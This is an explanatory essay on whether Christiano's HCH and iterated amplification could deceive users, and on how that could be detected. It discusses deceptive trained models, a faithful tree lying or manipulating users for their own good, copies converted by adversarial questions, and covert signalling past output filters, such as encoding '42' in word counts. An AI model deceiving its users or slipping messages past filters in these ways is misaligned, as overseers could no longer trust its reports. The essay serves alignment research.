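# Could HCH be deceptive, and could anyone tell?

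## What is HCH, and what would count as deception in it?

HCH is an idealised way of answering questions. A person gets a question and may put further questions to copies of themselves, each of whom may consult more copies, and so on without limit. The name is short for "Humans Consulting HCH" and is recursive, like the procedure. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want of them), published the idea in January 2016, and most people now read it in the reprint, Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). Nobody can build HCH, but some proposals for training AI systems use it as their target, meaning that the trained system should answer as a sensible person would after far more thought than any person has time for. People would rely on such a system for questions whose answers they cannot check, so it matters whether it could deceive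 them and whether they could find out.

### The tree

Christiano defines HCH in terms of a question-answering machine on Hugh's desk. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult that same machine. If H(Q, M) is the answer Hugh gives to question Q when he has machine M, then HCH is a machine M for which M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q.

Unrolling that equation gives a tree with Hugh at the root. Below him are the copies he consults, and below them are the copies they consult. Each copy is a node and knows only the question it received and the answers that came back to it.

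*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) breaks down the question of which of two public transit designs, A or B, a city should choose. Hugh, at the root, cannot judge the whole question at once, so he asks which design is more useful, which costs more in total, and what could go wrong with each. The copy who gets the cost question doesn't see the other two. He splits it into questions about construction costs, maintenance costs, non-financial costs such as disruption to the city, and how to weigh present costs against later ones. A third Hugh gets only the construction question. He looks for comparable projects, works out what they cost and how this one differs, and replies, without needing to ask another copy, that A will cost (say) a fifth more to build. The Hugh above him combines this with the other replies and reports that A will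 be more expensive for twenty years and cheaper afterwards. The root reads that sentence alongside one about usefulness and one about risks, and picks a design.

The root never sees the comparable projects, only a sentence based on them. That sentence also reflects a value judgement, because somebody two levels down had to decide how much a cost in thirty years should count today.

In the comments on Christiano's post, a reader called Richard_Kennaway asked why the questioning would ever stop, since if Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of Hugh will ask the machine too. Vaniver replied that some ways of using the machine do fail. If Hugh forwards every question unchanged, he builds "an infinite tower that never does any work". But he will get his answers back if he answers what he can and breaks up only what he can't, as long as the pieces keep getting easier.

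A more serious gap in the definition is that the equation can have more than one solution. If Hugh forwards every question to the machine, any machine satisfies it. A commenter called cousin_it offered a worse case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Suppose the machine returns this text to every question, and Hugh always consults the machine before he writes. Then Hugh writes the text too, the equation holds, and a machine that wrecks Hugh's judgement counts as HCH under the definition. Christiano accepted the point. When the chain of questions has no end, specifying the person does not determine a single HCH, and somebody has to rule out the bad solutions. A tree with a set number of levels avoids this problem because the copies at the bottom have no machine. Hugh's unaided judgement determines their answers, which determine the answers at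 the next level, and so on up.

Another of cousin_it's suggestions was a finite tree with ten levels, where each person thinks for one day and can ask ten questions. That tree has 1,111,111,111 people, who put in about three million person-years between them. A billion of them are on the bottom level and have nobody to ask. Christiano guessed that the hardest problem such a tree could solve was "in the ballpark" of starting without calculus and arriving at general relativity, at least if the copies could also pass each other pointers (references to material, in place of the material itself). He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it was also less optimistic, replying that one day isn't enough to get fluent even in calculus. The exchange ends with cousin_it asking what a typical day would look like for the people at each level.

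The question remains open despite the three million person-years, because nobody in this tree ever becomes an expert in anything. Whatever a copy learns during his day is lost unless it fits into the reply he sends up.

The optimistic case usually starts with a single mind that has a very long time to think. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, an account of Christiano's views that Christiano endorsed as reasonable, Alex Zhu (2018) guesses that someone with an IQ of 180 could get from arithmetic to a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. Zhu also guesses that each 20-point drop in IQ multiplies the time by a hundred, so someone with an IQ of 120 would need two billion years. Even if these guesses are right, many separate days of thinking may not add up to one long reflection.

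This is one reason there are two versions of HCH. In weak HCH, the kind described so far, copies only ask questions and return answers. In strong HCH, they can also talk to each other directly and read and write a shared memory, so knowledge can accumulate outside any one copy. Zhu notes that most people mean the weak version when they write "HCH", whereas Christiano had come to mean the strong one. Most of what follows applies to both, though shared memory gives a misleading message many more readers than the one person who asked for it.

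Christiano also defined versions that someone could in principle run. HCHᴾ replaces the perfect copy with a prediction program P, so it is P's prediction of what Hugh would say after consulting HCHᴾ. (Asking P to predict the ideal HCH instead would probably give better predictions but is harder to implement.) Another variant takes its predictions from a betting market. In max-HCHᴬ, a learning program A produces whatever output will get the best rating from a person who can consult max-HCHᴬ. This last definition is especially relevant to deception because A's output is selected for its effect on the person rating it, rather than for matching what Hugh would say, and misleading that person is one way to get a good rating.

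Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", and added, "It's got plenty of problems, but for now I don't know anything better." He was also unsure whether versions that could be run in practice would still reflect the person's judgement. He thought a more guarded Hugh would make the system weaker but more likely to serve Hugh's interests.

### Training towards the tree

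The tree can't be built directly because there aren't a billion copies of Hugh. Iterated amplification, the training scheme in the paper with the transit example, is meant to produce the tree's answers using one Hugh and a machine-learning model, by alternating two steps.

1. Amplify. Hugh takes a question and answers it with the current model as his assistant. He puts a subquestion to the model, reads the reply, puts another, and after a fixed number of these writes his own answer.
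2. Distil. The trainers train the model to give, from the question alone, the answer that Hugh gave with help.

Then the improved model takes over as Hugh's assistant and the two steps repeat. At the start the model answers at random, so it first learns the answers Hugh can give unaided. In the next round, Hugh has assistants who can do what he can do alone, and the model learns the answers of a two-level tree. If every round went perfectly, ten rounds would yield the ten-level tree, and no single question would have taken more than one Hugh and ten calls to the model. In practice, Christiano and colleagues ran the steps in parallel and trained a second model to stand in for the human and save his time. An amplified system is any person or model made more capable in this way, by consulting many copies or assistants.

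*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes training a model M to imitate Amp(M), which is a human answering with access to M. HCH is the limit of this training. Once M and Amp(M) give the same answers, there is nothing left for M to learn, and M answers as a human with M would, which is what Christiano's equation states. Reaching that point exactly would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so every real system will fall short of it by an unknown amount.

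The 2018 experiments fell far short of HCH. They covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written algorithm played the part of Hugh. The model learned to solve these problems almost as fast as one trained directly on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of demonstrations of how to split a problem, while the direct method needed tens of millions of solved examples. Christiano and colleagues said that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can break up interesting real questions.

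The finished model contains no tree, which matters a good deal for deception. Training uses the division into subquestions only to produce example answers, and the model may arrive at the same answers by a quite different route. According to Zhu's FAQ, the relation between HCH and the trained agents is "very commonly misunderstood", and no agent at any stage of the process thinks like an HCH. The nearest thing is the amplification step, when several copies of the model work on one problem. Zhu also warns that imitation is not the whole of Christiano's plan. In the fuller version, the amplified system also audits the newly trained model at random, examines its reasoning in depth, and penalises it heavily for anything subversive.

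Debate is a related scheme that replaces HCH's division of labour with an argument. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems see the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides who won, on an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries only to raise its own chance of winning. The scheme rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is so, one can hope that optimal play, the behaviour of debaters who can't improve their chances by changing strategy, is honest. Like HCH, debate has a tree, made up of all the possible arguments and counterarguments, but the judge sees only one path through it. Irving and colleagues treated their central claim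 as something to test, and in the accompanying announcement, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI conceded that nothing guarantees optimal play or correct statements. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) says that the original paper neither formalised nor analysed the game. That is a little harsh, because the paper does prove a result about optimal play when the judge is an algorithm, though for human judges it offers only the hope that optimal play is honest.

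### Who would be doing the deceiving?

"Could HCH be deceptive?" is really several questions, because a user who gets a misleading answer might have any of three things to blame.

One case is the ideal HCH itself. Every copy of Hugh is faithful and shares his values, nothing has broken, and the copies together conclude that their users would be better off believing something false. Even if Hugh is as honest as anyone alive, his honesty in ordinary life is weak evidence about what he would do with three million person-years of thought behind him and a view of the consequences that his users lack. Whether a faithful HCH of an honest person would deceive us depends on people and their values, not on machine learning.

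Another is a computation that the people in the tree carry out without understanding it, as clerks can follow a procedure correctly without knowing what it is for. A strong HCH can run any program this way, and Zhu likens the people in it to ants in a colony, workers in a larger system that does the thinking. If that system has an aim, it may not be Hugh's. Some copies might also come across an argument that leads them to adopt other goals. In either case, the root passes on a misleading answer in good faith. These cases raise the questions of how deception could arise inside the tree and whether someone could build the tree to detect deceivers within it.

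The trained model is the only one of the three that anyone will ever run. It may give the answers HCH would give with no further purpose, or it may be deceptive and give those answers only for now, because doing so serves some goal of its own. Hubinger distinguishes this kind of deception from problems with the people in the tree. If those people follow a misaligned policy, by accident or on purpose, the model is trained toward a bad target, which is a failure of outer alignment. If the model becomes deceptive while being trained toward a good target, that is a failure of inner alignment. Can we tell a model that imitates HCH from one that only appears to?

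Confusing Hugh with a model trained on his answers leads to bad arguments. A proof that Hugh would never lie doesn't show that the model won't, and if the model does lie, that isn't evidence against Hugh. Debate adds two more possible deceivers, the debaters, who might deceive the judge.

### Deception, error, manipulation, refusal

An output is deceptive if the system chose it because it would cause the user to believe something false. This includes true statements chosen to mislead as well as lies. In the transit example, if the tree were trying to get the city to build B, it could deceive the user by reporting a maintenance cost for A that it knows is too high. It could also deceive the user by truthfully reporting that A broke down eleven times in its first month elsewhere, while leaving out that A has run without a fault since.

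In an honest error, the Hugh with the construction question bases his figure on a project he wrongly thinks is comparable. The figure is a third too high, and everyone above him believes it. The city may end up with the wrong trains, but no one chose the figure because it was wrong. An error can also come from the group more than from any one member. Zhu describes an operator who wants more revenue for YouTube. One group of assistants proposes raising the number of views, and another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, raises it by counting every view three times. The operator then sees a false number, though perhaps nobody in the system set out to give him one.

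Manipulation means steering someone's choice by bypassing their judgement, with or without a falsehood. Suppose every line of the report on B is accurate, but it opens with a long description of a child's death at a station like B's, placed there because a shaken reader will not read as far as the costs. The report manipulates the reader even though it gives him no false beliefs.

Some cases are hard to classify. Zhu worries about an assistant that reasons only in ways its operator approves of and still "accidentally" leads him to an appalling conclusion, such as the FAQ's example of suicide bombing. No part of the assistant aims to produce a false belief, so this isn't deception. It probably isn't manipulation either, if the operator would endorse each step on reflection. Zhu thinks the problem may be severe, but compares it to having a very clever human assistant whose help drastically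 changes your mind, and reports that Christiano's agenda does not try to prevent it. That limit seems reasonable, though a system that is free of deception by this definition can still do its user great harm.

Refusing to answer is not deceptive in itself. A tree that tells the city it will not compare the two designs has misled no one. Nor is it deceptive to admit ignorance. In the toy experiments, the algorithm that played Hugh returned "?" whenever the replies from below were inconsistent or did not settle the question. Irving and colleagues say of debate that "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous", and the same applies to a tree. But a tree is deceptive if it has the answer and returns "?" so that the city will think it cannot answer.

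These cases differ mostly in the reason behind the output, which the output itself doesn't show. An inflated maintenance cost reads the same whether a copy three levels down misread a table or wanted B to win. With a real tree, an investigator could at least go through the messages between the copies and find where the figure went wrong, even if the messages didn't reveal the motive. A distilled model has no such messages because it produces its answer without running a tree.

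## Would a faithful HCH of an honest person deceive us?

David Udell argues in *HCH and Adversarial Questions* that if we choose a person who wouldn't mislead us, a tree of that person's copies won't mislead us either.

Udell gives two reasons to trust HCH's answers. The copies have the same interests as the person they copy, so if that person wouldn't deliberately manipulate the users, neither will they. Like that person, they also make an honest effort, give an answer and stop, whereas a machine built to maximise some quantity might go to any lengths to raise it. Udell does worry about adversarial questions, inputs that turn a copy against the people it works for, and much of his paper is about keeping them out. But as long as the copies stay loyal, he thinks we can be sure that HCH shares our goals.

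Joe Collman, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that loyal copies are enough to produce deception. In his view, a faithful HCH will lie, manipulate or leave a question unanswered whenever the person it copies would do so with the same resources and time to think.

### Values, goals and a trillion dollars

Collman distinguishes values from goals. Hugh keeps his values in the tree, but many of his goals change, because a goal is often only a means to something he values, and which means make sense depends on what he can do. In everyday life he has a desk and a working day, while at the root of a tree he may have a billion assistants. Collman compares Udell's inference to arguing that if a person wouldn't do something, they wouldn't do it with a trillion dollars either. The fact that Hugh has never bought a newspaper to stop a war doesn't show that he wouldn't, because he has never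 been able to.

Collman accepts part of Udell's claim, agreeing that the HCH of a decent person probably won't manipulate anyone for the sake of it, since that would take values that person doesn't have. But it might manipulate people as a means to something else, for example if the copies conclude that their users are moral monsters and that there is too little time to persuade them honestly. Users and Hugh will also disagree about some values from the start, so even a tree that follows Hugh's values exactly won't always follow the users'.

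All this assumes that Hugh values honesty as a means, or at least that something else can outweigh it. Many people value honesty for more than its results. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, describes a man called Alex who admires somebody who prizes honesty. (IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, another name for iterated amplification, which Byrnes thinks is a dead end.) Alex could win his hero's approval by pretending to be honest. But while he is considering the plan, he imagines his hero being appalled by it, however well it would work later. Honesty of this kind doesn't depend on the fear of getting caught, so more power wouldn't remove it, which supports Udell's view. However, Byrnes adds in a footnote that Alex may go ahead anyway if other considerations outweigh this one, and a tree that can foresee catastrophes will sometimes have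 very strong reasons to deceive.

One could choose a stricter person as Hugh. Collman considers this for debate in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, imagining a judge called "Kant 2.0" who follows rules whatever the consequences. He sees two problems. Someone might argue this judge out of his principles, and we may not want answers that rest on the values of such a person. The first problem looks worse in HCH, where Kant 2.0 has millions of person-years to reconsider. The second seems weaker for honesty than for rules in general, because plenty of people would be glad of an adviser who never lies, even when honesty does some harm, as long as he is free to say nothing.

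### The capital of France

Collman's main example is contrived, as he says. Someone asks HCH for the capital of France. Hugh knows that outputting "42" will save the world and that any other output will doom it. If HCH works as intended, it outputs "42", because that is what Hugh would do.

The example separates two meanings of "aligned". A system is task-aligned if it does the task it was given as well as it can, by its users' standards. It is aligned in the broader sense if it does what a person would want it to do. The two usually agree, but they differ when the person wouldn't want anyone to do the task. Answering "Paris" completes the task but dooms everyone, and Collman has yet to see an argument for calling a system that gives that answer aligned. He concludes that HCH takes in text and puts out text that we hope will be an answer, so it isn't really a question-answerer.

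The answer "42" ignores the question but isn't strictly deceptive, because nobody who asks for the capital of France and reads "42" comes away with a false belief about France. But suppose the world will end unless the user believes for the next hour that the capital is Lyon. A Hugh who would send "42" would also lie and send "Lyon" unless he minds lying far more than not answering, and few people would mind it that much with the world at stake.

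Collman also gives a more ordinary case. Suppose an accurate answer to our question would improve the world, but the answer to the best question HCH can think of would improve it a thousand times as much. An HCH that shares our goals answers that question instead of ours. It may not get to ours afterwards, because 100,000 other questions may be more important.

This case is much more likely to arise than the one with "42", but it gives HCH little reason to lie. Hugh can write "Your question can wait, read this first" and say why. He needs to deceive the users only if knowing his reasons would make them reject his advice, or if there is no time to persuade them. The risk of deception therefore grows as Hugh's conclusions move further from the users' opinions. Choosing someone who agrees with the users today reduces this risk only partly, because after that much thinking Hugh may agree with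 nobody, including his original self.

The answer "42" might never reach the root, because Hugh knows the capital of France and can answer without consulting anyone. The disaster comes to light only if somebody in the tree asks whether anything matters more than the question. But Hugh can consult copies freely, so if he is conscientious he might well ask that every time. The reply may be only an instruction to write "42", with the reasoning left several levels down. Collman thinks that the same feature would make some forms of debate safer. If a judge sees only one small piece of an argument, and the rules tell him to do X, the bare conclusion "don't do X" probably won't persuade him. Hugh, at the root of the tree, has less protection than that judge, because the advice comes from copies of himself, whom he has every reason to trust, and he can always ask them for more of the argument.

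If Collman is right, an HCH is also harder to check. An aligned HCH would sometimes manipulate people for their own good, so catching one manipulating its users wouldn't settle whether it was misaligned. An investigator who found the message recommending "Lyon" would have to work out whether the world had really been about to end.

### Is a meek assistant enough?

Udell answered that HCH doesn't need to be this wise. He had understood the plan as building a first AI research assistant to help with later alignment research. A "meek, slavish" hierarchy that works on whatever its users ask, even when they ask poor questions, would be enough for that. The users could then have it help design a second system that could deal with the problem of people asking for the wrong things. Udell admits that meek systems fail in ways that an enlightened ruler wouldn't, since their users still have to think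 hard about what to ask them to do.

Collman had seen no argument that iterated amplification would produce a meek assistant, though he had no objection to one. The reason for trusting the trained system was that it imitates a person. If we want it to be meeker than that person, then in some cases we want it not to imitate him, and in those cases that reason no longer applies. Collman says he doesn't know how to complete the argument that results: the system is aligned because it imitates the human, sometimes it doesn't imitate the human, "but it's still aligned because..."

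The trainers could tell Hugh to stick to the question, and most of the time he would. But Collman doesn't see how anyone could hold him to it when he thinks it better not to. It is also often unclear what counts as sticking to the question, such as when the city asks which transit design to choose and Hugh replies that it should build neither.

Instead of relying on an instruction, the trainers could filter out every off-topic answer, provided software can recognise an on-topic one. In the French example, the filter would block "42". Collman objects that this changes what Hugh can send but not his values or motives. Hugh still knows that the world depends on "42", and he'll try to convey it by whatever means the filter allows, perhaps through the number of words in a dull paragraph about Paris. The general worry is that an agent that can't take its preferred route will take the closest one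 still open. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* lists this worry, known as "nearest unblocked strategy", among the standard concerns about AI systems with long-term aims.

The filter could make deception worse. Without it, Hugh can send an answer that openly ignores the question, which misleads nobody. If the filter accepts only the name of a French city, he can still influence the world by naming the wrong one. Even the tightest filter, which accepts only "yes" or "no", lets him write "no" when he knows the answer is "yes". Collman thinks that, in the debate setting, such limits would remove question-ignoring for practical purposes, but would make the system much less useful, and unsafe wherever the only safe reply is that the question rests on a misunderstanding.

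Another approach is to give the tree only dry technical work, where a reason to mislead people will seldom come up. In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, argues that how much a trained system models people depends mostly on its task, and much less on whether people supply the feedback. On that view, a system trained by iterated amplification to do physics might know little about manipulating anyone. This is a reasonable hope for the trained system, but not for the ideal HCH, because Hugh knows about people whatever subject we give him.

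Udell's intended task, helping to design the next generation of AI, isn't dry in the relevant sense either. Collman points out that once a tree can foresee that its answer will let somebody finish a powerful AI, that answer has enormous consequences, whether they arrive in two years or two minutes. Hugh could go very quickly from having no reason to stray from the task to having an obvious one, just as his users were getting what they built him for. Collman allows that the system might do enough useful work before then, but he finds that hope too vague to rely on.

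### Amplifying a corrigible assistant

Christiano has a different reply. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, people should picture a corrigible assistant in each box of HCH, not a human. "Corrigible" ordinarily means open to correction, and writers on AI often use it for a system that lets people switch it off. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) uses it much more broadly, for a system that helps its users find out whether they built the right AI and correct any mistakes. Such a system also keeps them informed about what it is doing, spares them unpleasant surprises, leaves them in effective control, and helps to ensure that their AI systems go on doing all this.

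Christiano wants to get this property by having the system serve its users' short-term preferences rather than their deepest values. In the short term, nearly everyone prefers not to be lied to and wants a machine to stop when they press the off button. A system that tries to satisfy these preferences needs no separate rule against lying. It also doesn't need a fine understanding of human values, because it is fairly easy to predict that someone would object to being misled. Christiano argues that this is easier than thinking up a clever deception.

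Christiano also explains why shared values aren't enough, and his view here is closer to Collman's than one might expect. Suppose a system has its users' long-term values and defers to them only because deferring serves those values. Then a slight difference between its values and theirs can make it their adversary, and it stops deferring. The faithful HCH of an honest person fits this description rather well. It has Hugh's values, and it is straightforward with its users as long as that serves those values. Christiano proposes amplifying something else, so his position doesn't rebut Collman's argument about amplified humans.

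A corrigible assistant asked for the capital of France would presumably say "Paris", add that something urgent has come up, and leave the decision to the user. In Collman's example, everyone dies as a result. Accepting such outcomes seems reasonable if they are rare and the benefit of honest answers is constant. It also fits the modest aims in Zhu's FAQ, where the plan is to build assistants that help people trying to prevent nuclear wars, not assistants that prevent the wars themselves.

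Much depends on whether the assistant seeks the approval the user would give now or the approval he would give after learning everything it knows. The user who has just asked about France doesn't want to hear "Lyon", but he would be grateful for the lie once he knew about the disaster. If the assistant seeks his informed approval, it is back to deceiving him for his own good. Christiano's design avoids this only as long as the assistant keeps to the user's current preferences.

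### What has to hold for corrigibility to survive

The first requirement is a corrigible assistant to amplify. A model that imitates Hugh wouldn't work, because it would have his values too. Zhu suggests starting from a question-answering system with broad knowledge of the world. Its trainers could keep it weak while they train it to be corrigible, for example by limiting how long it reflects. The idea is that while it is weak, it couldn't do anything dangerous that they wouldn't recognise. Collman concedes that his arguments from human motivation may not apply when a corrigible assistant is amplified instead of a person.

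Hiring a Hugh who promises to be corrigible isn't a substitute. In a podcast interview, the researcher Max Harms argues that corrigibility should be an AI's only objective, because any other goal, such as making the world good, gives it reasons to resist its users. Every person has other goals. *Corrigibility* describes an old disagreement between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of Christiano's approach. Yudkowsky fears that a principle which looks harmless in a system of limited intelligence will lead to extreme behaviour when a more intelligent one reconsiders it. Christiano replies that in his design corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a principle it explicitly considers. This may work for a trained assistant, but it isn't reassuring about a Hugh who has been instructed to defer, because he knows about his instructions and can think about whether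 they still make sense.

Corrigibility also has to survive when many assistants work together. Delegation tends to distort instructions, so if each assistant passes oversight to another, the one a hundred levels down may have a very odd idea of what the user cares about. Christiano argues that corrigibility tends to repair itself. An assistant with a slightly wrong picture of its user's preferences still knows that the user would like the picture to improve, so it asks, and it builds successors that ask. He compares such systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, who drift back towards the middle, where others imagine them on a balance beam. This requires the distortion at each step to be small enough that the assistant remains corrigible.

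Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the agenda, questions whether corrigibility can be preserved through the tree at all. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* points out that the approach depends on people having a notion of corrigibility that amplification preserves. Dai finds that when he tries to be corrigible, he builds a picture of the user and looks for an action that fits the request and the user's values and keeps the user in control. In the transit example, the node with the construction question doesn't know who is asking or why, so it can be corrigible only towards the node above it.

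Groups of well-meaning assistants can also go wrong together, as the ones that triple-counted YouTube views did, and a strangely compelling argument might lead a whole group astray. Zhu's FAQ lists two techniques that Christiano considers important here. Security amplification reduces the set of inputs that can lead the group astray, and reliability amplification combines assistants who are usually right into a group that is nearly always right. The simplest form of reliability amplification would be a majority vote. If nine assistants are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But a vote doesn't prevent the deception Collman describes, because copies of Hugh who have all concluded that the user is better off not knowing will all vote the same way.

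Finally, whoever oversees each round of training has to notice when a new model isn't corrigible. Zhu says explicitly that even a well-meaning overseer can't be trusted to do this if their evaluations are unreliable.

Christiano never claimed to have shown that these conditions hold. He called his argument "not at all formal" and gave "maybe 50–50" odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems. According to the FAQ, he would be far more pessimistic about his whole agenda if corrigibility turned out not to be safely learnable or not to be robust.

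*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) has since made some formal progress. According to the paper, earlier work didn't specify any goals that were both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. It gives a recipe for turning almost any goal into a corrigible version. The agent predicts how much reward it would get if it could block a change to its goals without giving up any reward to do so. When it accepts the change, that prediction sets its reward, so it gains nothing by resisting. In two small simulated worlds, agents learned such goals and behaved as intended. However, the paper defines corrigibility much more narrowly than Christiano does. Its definition covers only whether an agent accepts changes that its users request through the proper channels, and an agent could do that while lying to them about everything else.

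## How could deception arise inside the tree?

Even if Hugh would never mislead his users, he could pass on a deceptive answer in good faith. A single copy of him in the tree might have turned against the users, or the whole tree might be running a program that nobody in it understands.

### Adversarial questions

Udell's adversarial questions make a person rethink his goals so thoroughly that he stops answering in good faith. In the transit example, suppose the copy with the construction question comes across an argument that convinces him the city must not build A. He still has to send up a figure, and if he inflates it by a third, the copy above has little reason to doubt it because he knows it comes from a copy of himself.

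The term "adversarial example" comes from machine learning, where it means an input altered to make a model give a wrong output. Udell describes a model that learns to find bone tumours in X-rays from one hospital, where the machine gives every image a faint tint. If the model relies on slight differences in colour, it fails at a hospital with another machine, and anyone who knows its weakness can steer its diagnoses by adjusting the colours. Udell thinks people may have similar weaknesses. We know how sensible people respond to the arguments they have met so far, but a tree with three million person-years would produce arguments well beyond those.

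Ideological arguments are the only sort that certainly exists. In the last century, books and speeches persuaded many people to drop what they had cared about, take up a cause and recruit others to it. Udell doesn't consider this a serious danger for HCH, because whoever sets up the tree can choose someone who isn't easily converted, warn him about attempts to change his values, and have him work in the frame of mind he uses for research. Udell also doubts that a convincing case for a new worldview would fit into the 280 characters of a tweet, though he doesn't rule it out.

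Collman replied that the first 280 characters only have to get the reader to ask a question whose answer persuades him a little more. A converted copy can't follow up his own message, because his job ends when he replies, but he may not need to. Under Christiano's definition, the machine always gives the same answer to the same question, so the question that converted one copy will convert any other copy who receives it. The convert can write "Before you use this figure, ask what we owe to people who aren't born yet." If that was the question that converted him, the copy above will ask it and get a reply from another convert.

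Udell worries more about threats. In his example, a copy uses an automated theorem prover to check his formal models of the world for consequences he has missed. The program returns a valid proof that, unless he acts in a particular way, somebody will simulate many copies of him up to this moment and then torture them forever. He checks the proof for mistakes and finds none. Udell expects that even a level-headed person who knew to be on guard would give in. Nobody has yet met a convincing threat of this kind, which suggests they are rare among the ideas people have explored, but Udell thinks one might well exist somewhere.

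The example is weaker than it looks, because a valid proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises, and Hugh can reject the premise that there is such a torturer. He may also reason that if he never gives in to threats, nobody has much to gain by threatening him. Still, a tree may not be able to avoid decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Udell told a commenter that he worried about it because people may need a good deal of it to finish making AI safe, which is the work he wants HCH for.

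Udell asks whether an input that makes no argument, such as a short string of apparent nonsense, could change a reader's goals, much as flashing lights can set off an epileptic fit. Using only 26 letters and a space, one could write more than 10⁴⁰⁰ different messages of 280 characters. Almost all are gibberish, but Udell thinks some would probably change a reader's goals, because the brain didn't evolve to be secure and people have read only a tiny fraction of the possible messages. A person would almost never come across one by chance. Udell fears that a copy might have a computer search through possible answers without limiting it to the sort of thing people think of. He compares this to reading books that an adversary recommends instead of picking them at random from a library.

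A computer search for whatever people will approve of most might turn up a text that brainwashes them, while a search for prime numbers is unlikely to. Yudkowsky made this point in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, published in 2018. He imagines a tree of people with an IQ of 90 who each have one day to think. Together they run a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps and varies the highest-scoring candidates, and they score each candidate by how much they approve of it. Yudkowsky expects the search to end up hacking the people, who he says are "not secure systems".

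An adversarial question could also come from outside. A commenter asked Udell about a rival who uses AI to find a harmless-looking message that leads the tree to produce an adversarial question once it starts work. Udell answered that in his scenario, no such rival had access to HCH. Anyone who opened an HCH to the public couldn't make that assumption.

### One conversion in a billion

Nobody has measured how often a thoughtful person changes sides during a day's work, so any figure is a guess. But a guess is enough to see how the numbers behave. Take the ten-level tree of 1,111,111,111 people and suppose that each has a one-in-a-billion chance of conversion, independently of the others. The expected number of conversions is

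1,111,111,111 × 0.000000001 ≈ 1.1

and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000000001)^1,111,111,111 ≈ 1 − e^(−1.11) ≈ 0.67.

At this rate, one person would work for an average of 2.7 million years before changing sides. The tree still has a 67 per cent chance of containing at least one person who has changed sides.

The assumption of independence is wrong, though, because the copies are all Hugh. An argument that converts one of them would probably convert the others if they read it, and copies working on parts of the same question are likely to come across similar arguments, so conversions would come in clusters. If the average stayed at 1.1 per tree but converts always came a thousand at a time, only about one tree in 900 would contain any, but that tree would have at least a thousand. Clustered converts are also harder to notice, since a copy who doubts an answer and asks ten others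 about it may hear the same thing from all ten.

A convert's influence still has to get past everyone above him. Nine-tenths of the copies are on the bottom level, so he is most likely there, with nine people between him and the user. Each of them reads up to ten replies and combines them into one. Suppose a slanted reply has a one-in-two chance of slanting the reply above it. Then a slant from the bottom level reaches the user one time in 512. Across all ten levels, the expected number of slants that reach the user is about 0.0024 per tree, or one for about every 400 trees. If the chance at each level is one in ten, the expected number is one for every 100 million trees.

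The convert on the bottom level also knows very little. He may be asked what a kilometre of tunnel cost in some other city, with no hint of who wants to know, so he can't easily tell which lie would help his cause.

However, the chances of getting past each level aren't independent either, because every reader on the way up is a copy of the same man. A message that gets past one of them has a good chance with the next, and a message that completely persuades one may persuade all nine. In strong HCH, a persuaded reader can also use the shared memory to reach other copies without going through the levels. A message that each reader will want to pass on is therefore much more worrying than a crude lie about tunnels.

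### Patterns that repair themselves

In mathematics, an attractor is roughly a set of states that a process tends to fall into and then doesn't leave. In HCH, it would be a small set of messages where a person who receives one sends on another from the same set. For example, a very sad text might make Hugh so sad that whatever he writes next is very sad too.

This idea applies to the questions passed down the tree. A copy's first question depends only on the question he was asked, so the chain of first questions comes from applying one function repeatedly. Suppose Hugh responds to a question about malaria vaccines by asking about malaria drugs, and to a question about malaria drugs by asking about vaccines. The questions will alternate between the two forever. Any tree that finishes must end in copies who ask nothing, but the questions can still become very sad before that point.

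Answers moving up the tree are less regular, because each one also depends on the question and the other replies. Hardly any reply could make Hugh write something similar whatever the question was, so a pattern can at best have a good chance of surviving each step. If that chance is 90 per cent, the pattern has a 39 per cent chance of surviving nine levels, and in a deep enough tree it will almost certainly die out. But a pattern that gets stronger as it rises can last. If the chance of losing it is a tenth at the first step, a hundredth at the second, a thousandth at the third and so on, there is an 89 per cent chance that it never disappears.

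To last, a pattern also has to survive small changes. A string of gibberish that makes people copy it out would probably stop working as soon as somebody got a few characters wrong. A mood or a grievance survives much better, because a reader who gets a garbled version fills in the gaps from his own mind, and what he sends on may be closer to the original than what he received. So the most durable patterns in a tree would probably look like exaggerated forms of ordinary human tendencies.

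Deception could arise from the way a question is framed. If the root asks which design is cheaper, the copies below him think about money, and their replies make money look like the main issue. Deception could also arise from a persuasive case for working on something else, an apparent solution to the whole problem, a joke that people want to pass on, or a conspiracy theory.

A commenter put this view to Udell and called adversarial examples a misleading comparison. The commenter said that adversarial examples are almost impossible to eradicate but seldom matter unless a powerful adversary searches for them. Attractors can cause trouble without an adversary because human nature leads people to them, but changing how the tree works is more likely to eliminate attractors than adversarial examples. Udell agreed and said he had in mind something like the flashing lights.

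Most attractors would make HCH's answers worse without making them deceptive. If the copies can think only about money, for example, they give the city bad advice in good faith. A conspiracy theory is more dangerous because it can give the copies a motive to deceive. If they come to believe that the makers of A have bribed the city council, they have a reason to mislead the council and to warn each other, and their warnings spread the theory.

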